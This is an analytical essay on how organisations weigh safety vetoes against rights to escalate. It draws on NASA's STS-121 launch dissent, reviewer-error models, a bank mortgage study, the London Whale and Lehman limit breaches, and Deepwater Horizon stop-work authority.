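In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during Columbia's launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned the requests down. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe, and that this time they lacked the pictures that might have proved it.

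In August 2003 the Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, which only it could grant. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

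This would have closed two of the gaps that Challenger exposed. Mulloy could not have waived a constraint on his own boosters, and his project could not have kept O-ring erosion out of the anomaly reports. Aldrich testified that its absence from those reports was one reason he had not seen the problem coming. An independent check of readiness might have stopped the launch, but a power over waivers alone would not have, because no written criterion covered the temperature of the joints.

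NASA set up a less separate arrangement, which the agency's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, described to a NASA oral historian (2007). Headquarters held technical authority for major programmes such as the shuttle, although the people who exercised it at a review might work for the centre that ran the programme. For smaller projects, the centre's director held it. Safety staff took professional direction from O'Connor but worked for their centres, which also controlled their budgets.

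O'Connor said that several groups, including the Columbia board, had recommended giving headquarters more direct control over the centres' safety engineers. NASA had refused because the technical work happened at the centres, and a centre director without technical authority would be like the commander of a military base, in charge of "roads and commodes". The point about expertise is fair, but a centre director who employs a safety engineer also wants the centre's projects to succeed, and the board had wanted to keep safety oversight separate from that interest.

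O'Connor also wanted safety engineers to answer "yes if" more often than "no because". He said the shuttle's designers had to work around its reliability requirements several thousand times, so an engineer who only quoted the rules would not be much help. With so many workarounds, it matters a great deal who may grant a waiver.

### How a formal dissent moves up

Since 2007, NASA's rules for managing its space programmes (NPR 7120.5) have given anyone asked to support a decision three choices: agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and lodge a formal dissent. The second lets people record a doubt without starting a dispute.

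If an engineer formally dissents, she and the manager write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management. If she is not satisfied with the answer, she can take the dissent up level by level to the administrator, who heads the agency. The joint document addresses the failure at Challenger fairly directly, because a manager cannot tell his superiors that a matter is "resolved" when they have a document showing that it isn't.

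The rules also require the technical authorities to agree that a safety risk is acceptable, and astronauts or their representatives to consent to risks to the astronauts. Within a programme this works as joint consent, so the technical authorities can veto a risk, but the administrator can overrule them.

An appeal under this procedure does not automatically halt the disputed action. NASA prefers to settle a dispute before acting, but a programme manager may proceed at his own risk during the appeal if he informs the next level up. This is sensible for a design choice that engineers can reverse in a month, but an appeal against a launch would be worthless if the manager launched before it was decided. In practice, senior officials had to sign off on a shuttle launch at a flight readiness review, which gave dissenters a hearing while the shuttle was still on the pad.

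### Two refusals before STS-121

STS-121, NASA's second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia, strained this system in June 2006. On the first flight, a year earlier, Discovery's tank had shed a one-pound piece of foam from a wind deflector. NASA removed the deflectors but kept 37 small foam ramps that prevented ice from forming on metal brackets. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, but that computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds. A piece that size could damage the heat shield catastrophically if it broke off at the worst time and place.

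NASA's engineers therefore classed the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought a disastrous strike was more likely than not over about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted no-go on 17 June, at the end of a two-day readiness review. Each signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words of agreement above his signature, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable. The Marshall office responsible for the tank voted go, on condition that NASA redesigned the ramps as soon as possible.

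The dissenters wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying. Engineers had found cracks beneath the thick foam and could not explain why larger pieces had not already come off, so a larger piece might still come off. O'Connor thought that a bad enough hole might be impossible to repair in orbit, and that NASA would then lose the shuttle.

Michael Griffin, the administrator, gave his reasons publicly the same afternoon, in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had never caused a disaster. He thought the models were too pessimistic because they predicted worse foam loss than the flights had shown. He also wanted to be sure that a new design was better. He had reason to be cautious, because a redesigned ramp had already lost a large chunk in a wind tunnel where the old one shed very little, as Spaceflight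 Now reported.

Griffin's argument from 114 flights resembles Mulloy's from 24, and it is weaker than it sounds because the flight record was quite compatible with the engineers' classification. If "probable" meant an even chance of losing a shuttle to ramp foam in 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% per flight, and a fleet would still complete 114 flights without such a loss about 45% of the time. But Griffin proposed to fly only a few times before NASA changed the ramps, and at that rate the chance of losing a shuttle in three flights is about 2%.

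He also cited the schedule. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA needed it to finish the International Space Station. Waiting could mean rushing six flights into the final year, which would be more dangerous. He said that worrying about schedule risk four years ahead was his job, not that of the chief engineer or the safety office.

Griffin's most important reason was that foam damage would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could inspect it. If they could not repair it, they could shelter on the space station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected to have the shuttle Atlantis ready to fetch them by 21 August, with roughly a month to spare. Griffin therefore accepted a risk to the vehicle and the programme but denied that he was accepting one for the crew. He said he would move to shut down the programme if NASA lost another shuttle.

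The denial was slightly overstated, because Atlantis would have flown with the same ramps and O'Connor agreed that launching it would have been a hard decision. But he and Scolese shared Griffin's main conclusion. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they said they believed that the crew could return safely and that NASA was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

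### Why the dissenters did not appeal

O'Connor told reporters he had voted no partly to make sure Griffin made the decision himself. He thought the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself, but that the head of the agency could accept it. The no-go vote thus escalated the decision to Griffin, and it had served its purpose once he ruled. O'Connor said in an interview that he would not resign in protest, according to Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch*.

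O'Connor also had no one to appeal to. Normally a dissent at the review would have led to another meeting at a higher level, but Griffin had attended the review and accepted the risk there and then. "He was the appeal level", O'Connor said. Griffin heard the engineers directly, which was a great improvement on 1986, but no one who had missed the two days of argument would review the decision.

Griffin thought this was how it should work. He said safety officers and engineers had a duty to tell him exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". In his view, NASA would not need an administrator if it flew only when everyone agreed. OpenAI divides the roles of its safety advisers and chief executive in much the same way.

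This is a good argument against giving every reviewer a veto, but it does not show that the head of safety should not have one. NASA could have given only O'Connor a veto and still left most disagreements to Griffin. A better defence of the override is that O'Connor was judging the shuttle, but the decision also depended on the station, the budget and the schedule, which were not his job. That defence would have been much weaker if he had believed the crew would probably die. Both men said they would have found the decision harder, or acted differently, without the safe haven on the station.

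### What the safe return proved

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 after two weather postponements and landed at the first attempt, according to the *STS-121 Space Shuttle Mission Report* (Fricke, 2007). The report lists no in-flight anomalies for the tank.

The safe landing is almost no evidence of who was right. The shuttle would come home safely 99.3% of the time if the risk of losing it was 0.7%, and 99.9% of the time if Griffin was right and the risk was a tenth of that.

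The foam was better evidence. Cameras showed that some came off beside a ramp, but NASA (2016) reported that it weighed less than the 0.25 pounds allowed there and broke into smaller pieces. It also came off more than 135 seconds after launch, when the air is too thin to drive foam into the shuttle with much force. This gave some support to Griffin's view that the models were pessimistic, although a single flight could not rule out the loss of a larger piece on the next flight.

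The override looks better if judged on what Griffin knew in June. He took personal responsibility for it, heard the dissenters in person, gave his reasons two weeks before the launch and had a plan in case he was wrong. Its weakness was that "a few" flights set no fixed limit. The shuttle programme's manager hoped to start fitting new ramps that autumn. NASA's *Space Shuttle External Tank ET-128, STS-124* describes them at all 17 positions on the hydrogen section of the tank, but that mission flew in May 2008, after seven others had flown since STS-121. An override that relies on there being few launches should state the number, so that someone has to decide again after the last of them.

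### Starliner

NASA has since harshly judged its June 2024 launch of Boeing's Starliner capsule, even though everyone survived. On its first flight with a crew, Starliner took two astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, to the space station, and several thrusters failed on the approach. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA was not convinced and returned it empty that September. The roles were reversed from 1986, when the contractor had said no and NASA had pressed for a launch. Starliner landed without trouble, but a safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong to doubt the capsule, or that Griffin was right to launch Discovery.

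Wilmore and Williams came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after nine months. NASA had by then appointed an independent team to investigate, and it published the team's report in February 2026. According to NASA, the investigators found that hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the testing that shows hardware can do its job), "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" had together created risks that did not meet the agency's standards for human spaceflight.

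The gaps in testing matter most for risk acceptance. Griffin knew which part worried his engineers, roughly how much foam it might shed and what he would do if it did. An official who accepts an inadequately tested spacecraft can follow every step of the approval process and still not know how much risk he is accepting. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, put some of the blame on NASA. Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* quoted him as saying, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space". Boeing replied that it had made substantial technical progress and "driven significant cultural changes", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

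NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). Nobody had died, so the agency was judging the launch by the danger it had accepted rather than by its outcome.

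## Wrongful stops and missed harms

A risk officer can stop a launch that would have been safe (a wrongful stop) or let through one that does harm (a missed harm). Discovery's safe return in 2006 could not show whether O'Connor and Scolese had come close to a wrongful stop, and a single launch seldom can. But a company that launches many products will make both mistakes at some rate. A veto produces more wrongful stops than an escalation right and fewer missed harms, so the choice depends on how large these differences are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

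### Two fallible reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that when an organisation's members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, the way it combines their judgements affects which errors it makes.

Suppose two reviewers check every launch. Each passes 90% of safe launches and 30% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must approve, 81% of safe launches (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of harmful ones (0.3 × 0.3) go ahead. If either can approve, a launch stops only when both reject it, so 99% of safe launches and 51% of harmful ones go ahead.

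| Rule | Safe launches that go ahead | Harmful launches that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Either can approve | 99% | 51% |

With a binding veto, the risk officer is the single reviewer in the first row. Joint consent is the second rule. An escalation right works like the third, because the launch goes ahead if the risk officer is satisfied or if the chief executive overrules her. A superior who hears only her objections can only turn a stop into a launch, so sending them upwards is not an extra safeguard.

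Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the calculation to n reviewers, of whom at least k must approve. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of launch with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. They also worked out when a company should require everyone's approval, which gives each reviewer a veto. If one launch in ten is harmful, our two reviewers should both have to approve when a harmful launch costs more than about 3.9 times what a safe one earns. Out of 100 launches, the stricter rule gives up 16.2 safe ones to avoid 4.2 harmful ones, and 16.2 divided by 4.2 is about 3.9.

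With 15 such reviewers, the figure rises to about six million. Fourteen approvals are overwhelming evidence that a launch is safe, so the company should almost always ignore a lone objector. A rocket countdown is different because each person in the poll judges one system, and a single no-go may be the only sign of a leaking valve. Vetoes make sense there, but they also stop some sound launches. If the people at 15 positions each wrongly say no 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 say go on only 0.99^15 = 86% of sound launches, and vetoes stop the other 14%. Cutting each person's error rate to 0.1% would reduce the share of sound launches stopped to 1.5%.

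*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the theory, using more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more of their managers to agree bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as Sah and Stiglitz had predicted. Csaszar could count the missed opportunities because a stock has a price whether or not a fund buys it, but a company that stops a launch usually never learns how the product would have done.

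### The officer and her superiors

Suppose a bank plans 100 launches, of which 10 are harmful. The risk officer objects to 7 of the harmful ones and mistakenly objects to 9 of the 90 safe ones. If she has a veto, all 16 launches stop. If she can only escalate, her superiors overrule 30% of her correct objections and 80% of her mistaken ones.

| Average result per 100 launches | Binding veto | Escalation right |
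|---|---|---|
| Harmful launches that go ahead | 3 | 5.1 |
| Safe launches stopped | 9 | 1.8 |

Compared with the veto, the escalation right allows 7.2 more safe launches and 2.1 more harmful ones. The veto gives the lower expected loss only if a harmful launch is more than 7.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 3.4, times as bad as a needless stop. If superiors cannot tell mistaken objections from correct ones, they overrule both at the same rate, and the threshold falls to 9 ÷ 7, or about 1.3, whatever that rate is.

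In general, let h be the share of launches that are harmful. The officer objects to a share d of the harmful launches and a share f of the safe ones. Her superiors overrule a share c of her correct objections and a share m of her mistaken ones. If a harmful launch costs H and a needless stop costs S, the veto is better when

H ÷ S > [(1 − h) × f × m] ÷ [h × d × c].

In the example, the right-hand side is (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3), which is again 3.4. If only one launch in 100 were harmful and nothing else changed, it would be about 38. Rare harms make a veto harder to justify because most objections are then mistaken, although rare harms may also be the most damaging.

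The right-hand side is the number of times superiors are right to overrule the officer for each time they are wrong. In the example they are right 77% of the time, which isn't good enough if a harmful launch is ten times as bad as a needless stop. A company can try to measure this ratio from its own records, because every overruled objection leads to a launch whose results it can follow.

Hospitals have figures of this kind. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations, and doctors can usually override the warning. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, had clinicians review 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Doctors had overridden 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones. Blocking all these prescriptions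 would have been better than allowing overrides only if ignoring a relevant alert did more than about 23 times as much harm as a needless block. That figure is probably too high for alerts in general, because the researchers chose ones that doctors often override. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant.

Other hospitals would get very different answers. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which experts considered anywhere from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. At 29%, a block would be better even if a missed warning did only half as much harm as a needless stop.

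### What the formula assumes

The comparison holds only under these conditions:

- Every launch is either safe or harmful. All harmful launches cost the same, and so do all needless stops.
- H is the extra cost of launching a harmful product instead of stopping it.
- The company wants the lowest average loss and does not mind how unevenly the losses fall.
- Nobody lifts the veto, and the officer does not withdraw it.
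- Under the escalation right, the launch waits for an answer, and getting one costs nothing.
- Superiors treat launches that the officer passes in the same way under both designs.
- The product team proposes the same launches under both designs, and the officer raises the same objections.

The formula holds even if the officer and her superiors tend to make the same mistakes, because c and m describe what superiors do once she has objected. Sah and Stiglitz's percentages are correct only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If our two reviewers read the same faulty test report and always make the same mistakes, requiring both to approve lets through 30% of harmful launches instead of 9%.

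Shared evidence still matters to the formula because it limits how well superiors can tell good objections from bad. A chief executive who knows about the forged documents only from the risk officer can't correct her figures, but he can add something if he knows that a cap on loans would limit the fraud. The whole difference between 1.3 and 3.4 comes from what superiors know that the risk officer doesn't, or judge better than she does. The figure can fall below 1.3 if they overrule her correct objections more often than her mistaken ones, perhaps because the riskiest products also promise the most revenue.

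H is much smaller for a launch that the company can quickly undo, such as the loan service, than for one it cannot, such as the publication of a model's weights. Averages are a poor guide when one harmful launch could destroy the company. If the twelfth launch bankrupts the bank, the bank cannot make up the loss on the remaining 88. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set H too low whenever outsiders bear the harm.

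A needless stop, by contrast, often only delays a launch. In the loan example, a week's delay costs £100,000. If the head of lending needs two weeks to satisfy the officer that the service is safe, S is £200,000, and the veto is better once a harmful launch would cost more than about £690,000. If the stop instead cancels a service worth £5 million to the bank, the threshold is about £17 million. A company can therefore make a veto more attractive by resolving objections quickly.

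Delay can cause harm, as researchers at the University of Pennsylvania learned when they tested a stronger prescribing alert. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with a certain common antibiotic raises the risk of bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual intervention by a pharmacist or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician completed a deliberately inconvenient procedure certifying that the patient needed both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% in the pharmacist group.

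The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had received a drug late, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so it cannot show whether wrongly stopping an order or wrongly allowing one did more harm. But it shows that a stop can change decisions far more than ordinary advice, even when there is a way around it, and can also delay people who need to proceed.

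People also behave differently when their powers change. O'Connor voted no-go on STS-121 partly to make Griffin decide, and he might have voted differently if his no had been final. Suppose a veto makes the bank's officer more careful, and she objects to 6 harmful launches and 4 safe ones. Compared with the original escalation right, the veto stops 2.2 more safe launches and prevents 1.1 more harmful ones, so it is better if a harmful launch is more than twice as bad as a needless stop. But if the responsibility makes her timid and she objects to only 4 harmful launches and 2 safe ones, the escalation right is better on both counts, whatever the value of H.

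The product team may change its behavior too, by fixing problems before the officer sees them or by hiding them, as loan officers sometimes do when a bank tightens its controls.

### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications to a bank that required risk managers' approval only for loans above a sharp risk threshold. The risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

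In the 2014 working version of the paper, Berg describes how a large European bank handled mortgage applications from February 2008 to September 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and a computer calculated a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The loan officer could grant safer loans alone. For riskier ones, a risk manager read the file and made the final decision, usually within a day or two. Of 76,372 applications, 8,512 needed a risk manager's approval, and the risk managers accepted about 80% of those.

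The reviewed loans were riskier to begin with, so simply comparing their default rate with that of the other loans (3.18% against 2.81% within two years) would have been misleading. But in May 2009 the bank extended the approval requirement to more kinds of loan. Berg compared the change in defaults among these loans with the change among loans whose rules had stayed the same. The odds of default fell by about 59% more among the newly covered loans.

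He also compared loans on either side of the new threshold, using those worth 90% to 100% of the home's value.

| Share that defaulted within two years | Rating 5 (never needed approval) | Rating 6 (needed approval from May 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 | 9.36% | 14.15% |
| From May 2009 | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Loans with the worse rating had defaulted more often until risk managers began reviewing them. Berg estimated that the review cut their odds of default by 66%. Loan officers might have adjusted the figures to keep weak applications away from the risk managers, so he repeated the analysis with the first figures they had entered. He still found an effect, though it was slightly smaller and less certain.

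Berg could not observe wrongful stops directly, because rejected applicants had no loan to default on. He estimated that 15% of them would have defaulted within two years, but the arithmetic in his footnote implies 10%. The 15% figure fits a rejection rate of one fifth, and the 10% figure fits a rate of one third. On either figure, at least 85% of the rejected applicants would not have defaulted in those two years.

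The rejections could still make sense. The bank earned about 1% a year on a loan and expected to lose about 31% of the loan if the borrower defaulted. At the 10% default rate, it turned away nine sound loans for each bad one. Over two years, those nine loans would have earned a total of about 18% of the value of one loan, less than the 31% the bank expected to lose on the bad one.

That calculation assumes that defaults fell only because risk managers rejected bad loans. In slides for a 2014 conference, Berg suggested that loan officers may also have sent in better applications because they knew that someone with different incentives would read them. He compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against proposed saints. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely blocked a candidate, but his presence made the others behave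 properly.

At the same conference, the economist DeYoung (2014) pointed out in *Session on “Risk Management”* that the bank had changed its rule in a downturn, when defaults were high, and that the change might not be profitable in a boom. He also asked how the change had affected the bank's earnings, growth and loan officer turnover, none of which Berg had measured.

Berg's result is good evidence for giving someone without a sales target the power to stop a risky loan. But his study compared that power with no review at all, so it isn't evidence that a veto works better than a right to escalate. A chief executive who heard the risk managers' objections might have rejected most of the same loans, or hardly any.

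It also applies poorly to rare, novel launches. The bank's possible loss on any one mortgage was limited, and the risk managers dealt with the same branches again and again. They also had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which kept them from becoming too cautious. Such a commitment would make no sense for an officer who reviews three major launches a year. If one in ten of those launches is harmful, the company will face about three harmful ones in a decade, and an officer as good as the one in the example will object to about two of them. Two cases are too few to estimate an overrule rate. The company will have to guess how often its officer and her superiors are wrong, though it may have a better idea of what a month's delay would cost and whether it could withdraw the product.

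## Routine overruling and unused vetoes

Risk officers and their superiors are influenced by their memory of earlier launches, which the calculation of wrongful stops and missed harms leaves out. A chief executive who has overruled the risk officer five times without trouble will probably listen less carefully the sixth time, and the officer may not bother to object a seventh time. A veto can also fall out of use, often because its holder never learns that there is something to stop.

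### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what is decided. In their model, real authority depends on who has the information. Suppose the bank's risk officer has a binding veto over new loan products:

1. The head of lending studies the possible versions of a product and proposes the one he likes best, which may not be the one she would choose.
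2. The officer decides how much effort to spend on finding out about them herself.
3. If she learns enough, she insists on the version she prefers.
4. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because his interests overlap with hers and she would probably do worse by choosing blind.

In step 4 she still has the formal authority, but he has the real authority.

Let E be the chance that she learns what she needs to know, and e the chance that he does. Her favourite version is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Her expected benefit is

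E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her investigation.

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.8, she makes the choice herself 20% of the time and rubber-stamps his choice 64% of the time. In the other 16%, neither knows enough to propose anything. Knowing everything instead of nothing would be worth (1 − αe) × B to her. That is 0.52B if α is 0.6 and 0.28B if α is 0.9. The more she trusts the head of lending, the less reason she has to check his work, so he gains real authority without any change to the rules.

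Overload has a similar effect, because an officer with forty products to review can't look closely at any of them. Urgency does too, because when a product will soon be obsolete, each day of checking costs a larger share of its profits, and the reviewer settles for a quick look. Aghion and Tirole suggest that someone whose proposal mainly benefits himself may gain by submitting it late. A reviewer who suspects this should look harder at late submissions.

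A veto can also make the head of lending less forthcoming. If his interests differ enough from the officer's, he does better to keep quiet and hope she approves his version than to help her find the one she prefers.

Step 4 assumes that even a proposal she dislikes is better than no product, which is a poor assumption if the product might cause serious harm. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed superior can still use her formal authority then, by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful option. A Qualified Person does this when she leaves a batch in quarantine because its test results are missing. Refusing approval in this way works only if the superior can verify the evidence.

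### How objections lose weight

With an escalation right, the chief executive has the formal authority and the risk officer supplies information. Her reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that he will have to rely on her. If the share of cases he decides on his own information rises from 20% to 60%, that reward halves, and she investigates less. In the model, he has information of his own when he overrules her. A chief executive who overrules her out of habit discourages her just as much without being any better informed.

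A chief executive can easily get into the habit of overruling the risk officer. Suppose the officer objects to products that she correctly believes have a 5% chance of causing serious fraud. If the chief executive overrules her on five of them, there is a 77% chance that none will cause serious fraud (0.95⁵). It takes 14 such launches for at least one serious fraud to become more likely than not. The chief executive therefore sees five false alarms, even though five good outcomes are only weak evidence against the officer's judgement.

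Limits can lose their force in the same way. A breached limit works like an automatic objection, and managers can remove that objection by raising the limit, without overruling anyone by name. Raising it may be reasonable if the business has grown or the old limit was badly chosen. But if a company discovers such reasons only after each breach, its limits follow the risk it already takes instead of constraining it.

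### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Compliance Week reported that London traders in the bank's chief investment office made the trades. The positions were so large that the trades became known as the London Whale trades. The main public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff drew on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents.

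The chief investment office repeatedly breached its risk limits in the months before the losses became public. In January 2012 it exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then adopted a new model that gave a much lower estimate. This ended the breach even though the traders were still adding to their positions.

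In February another risk gauge showed that the bank could lose $6.3 billion on the trades. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. The figure came close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the gauge estimated the loss in an extremely bad year rather than forecasting the actual one. Even so, the bank should have investigated a figure that large before anyone rejected it.

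The person who rejected the warning worked in risk management, so no trader or chief executive had to overrule him. A count of overruled objections would therefore not have included the most important warning of the year.

### Lehman Brothers

After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, a court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to examine why. The investment bank had a firm-wide limit on its "risk appetite", the amount it could expect to lose and still make a minimal profit, and compared its risks with that limit daily. According to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2010), Lehman told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in writing that the limit was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed under any circumstances.

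Valukas found that Lehman had repeatedly exceeded its own limits and controls (CNNMoney, 2010). He said at a hearing covered by Courthouse News that Lehman responded by raising the limits. It increased the firm-wide limit for its 2007 financial year, as it moved into riskier long-term investments. It also left some of these investments out of its stress tests and chose not to enforce a separate limit on the size of single transactions. Traders had no power to change the firm-wide limit, so it could restrain them, but it could not restrain the executives who had that power.

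Lehman's risk officers were badly placed to resist. In 2006 and 2007 they reported to the head of a business line instead of directly to senior management. In 2007 Lehman also moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to another post and gave her job to its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara.

The SEC had power that it did not use. Valukas said the agency could have used its programme for supervising investment banks to compel Lehman to act. Mary Schapiro, who became the SEC's chairman after the collapse, agreed that the agency could have pushed its authority further, and described the programme as undermanaged and never adequately staffed. An understaffed agency leaving its power unused fits Aghion and Tirole's account of overload.

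Enforcing the limits might not have saved Lehman, which also depended on short-term loans that its lenders could refuse to renew. But it would have forced executives to argue about the riskiest deals before making them.

### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. It is one of the broadest vetoes in industry on paper, because a new recruit can use it against a manager, but in practice it usually only delays the job. Under the American offshore rules that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) examined, someone chosen by management decides when the danger has passed and work can resume.

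Both main companies on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a policy of this kind. An executive of BP, which was in charge of the well, testified that the company wanted every employee to know they could stop the job. Transocean, which owned the rig, went further, requiring its employees to interrupt an operation to prevent an accident. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and releasing almost five million barrels of oil.

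*Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by the offshore regulator BOEMRE, found no evidence that anyone aboard had identified a risk that day that would justify shutting down. But when the crew tested whether the cement in the well would hold back oil and gas, they found a pressure difference between two pipes that should have alerted them to a problem. They discussed it, ran a second test and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that proved unfounded. At around 7:45 p.m. they concluded that the test had succeeded. By the time they noticed that the well was flowing, at 9:42, it was too late.

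The crew had the authority to stop work but did not understand why they should. BP had made several decisions that added to the risk and had not explained them to Transocean. In an audit of Transocean the month before, Lloyd's Register found that rig crews "don't always know what they don't know". The same audit found strong mutual trust and a robust safety culture on the Deepwater Horizon, so fear of managers does not obviously explain what happened that night.

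BP's incentives still favoured carrying on. BOEMRE's investigators reviewed the 2009 performance evaluations of 13 BP staff involved with the well and found that 12 of the evaluations measured cost savings. On the day of the blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run before taking a measurement in the well. John Guide, a BP manager, answered that they would "never know if your million dollar flush run was needed". The run had nothing to do with the failed cement, but the same complaint can be made about any precaution, because when a precaution works, the company sees what it cost but not the accident it prevented.

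According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011), the investigators nevertheless listed the crew's failure to stop work among the contributing causes. CSB objected to this reasoning. The American rules written after the accident gave workers both the authority and the responsibility to stop dangerous work, so a worker might be criticized for stopping a job or blamed for letting it continue, even if nobody had explained the hazard. CSB warned that some workers would protect themselves by trying not to notice problems.

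British and Norwegian law gave workers' safety representatives powers but no duty to stop work. A Norwegian representative could halt work that posed an immediate danger until the labour inspectorate decided whether it could continue, and was not liable for the employer's losses. This was a binding veto that an outside body could lift. The CSB wanted American regulators to have a similar role when workers and managers disagreed about restarting work.

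### Why workers do not stop

In some accidents, workers saw the danger and carried on. Before a fatal explosion on a platform owned by Black Elk Energy in 2012, contractors kept working because they were afraid of losing their jobs, according to federal investigators cited by CSB. In an anonymised case published by H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, a control-room operator had the authority to shut down a plant without anyone's approval, and his training materials made this clear. He did not shut it down when pressure and temperature rose rapidly, and a cloud of flammable vapour exploded. He told investigators he had not felt comfortable using his authority.

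For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether workers stop work depends on their circumstances as well as their willingness. Fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk and worries about job security could make stopping harder. Support from managers and teammates made it easier, as did a written policy that workers could point to as their reason for stopping.

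Focus groups rely on what people remember and are willing to say in front of colleagues. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) instead reports on three months of observation at a water utility, where the lead researcher accompanied six repair crews. The crews stopped work often, usually by handing the job to another crew, and didn't think of this as a safety decision. They found it easy to stop when they could present stopping as the best way to get the job done. A written procedure might make them consider stopping but rarely made them do it, because the next crew would probably face the same obstacle.

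Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that policies and assertiveness training are the best way to help workers stop a job, and suggest giving them another way to finish it. The study was small, and fixing a leaking pipe is very different from launching a bank product. But the bank's risk officer would also find it easier to object on Thursday if she could propose an alternative to cancelling, such as opening the service only to existing customers, whose identities the bank has already checked.

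### What an overrule rate can show

The overrule rate, the share of a risk officer's objections that her superiors set aside, is an imperfect measure of her real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that such counts need correcting for self-censorship, since people stop making proposals they expect to be rejected.

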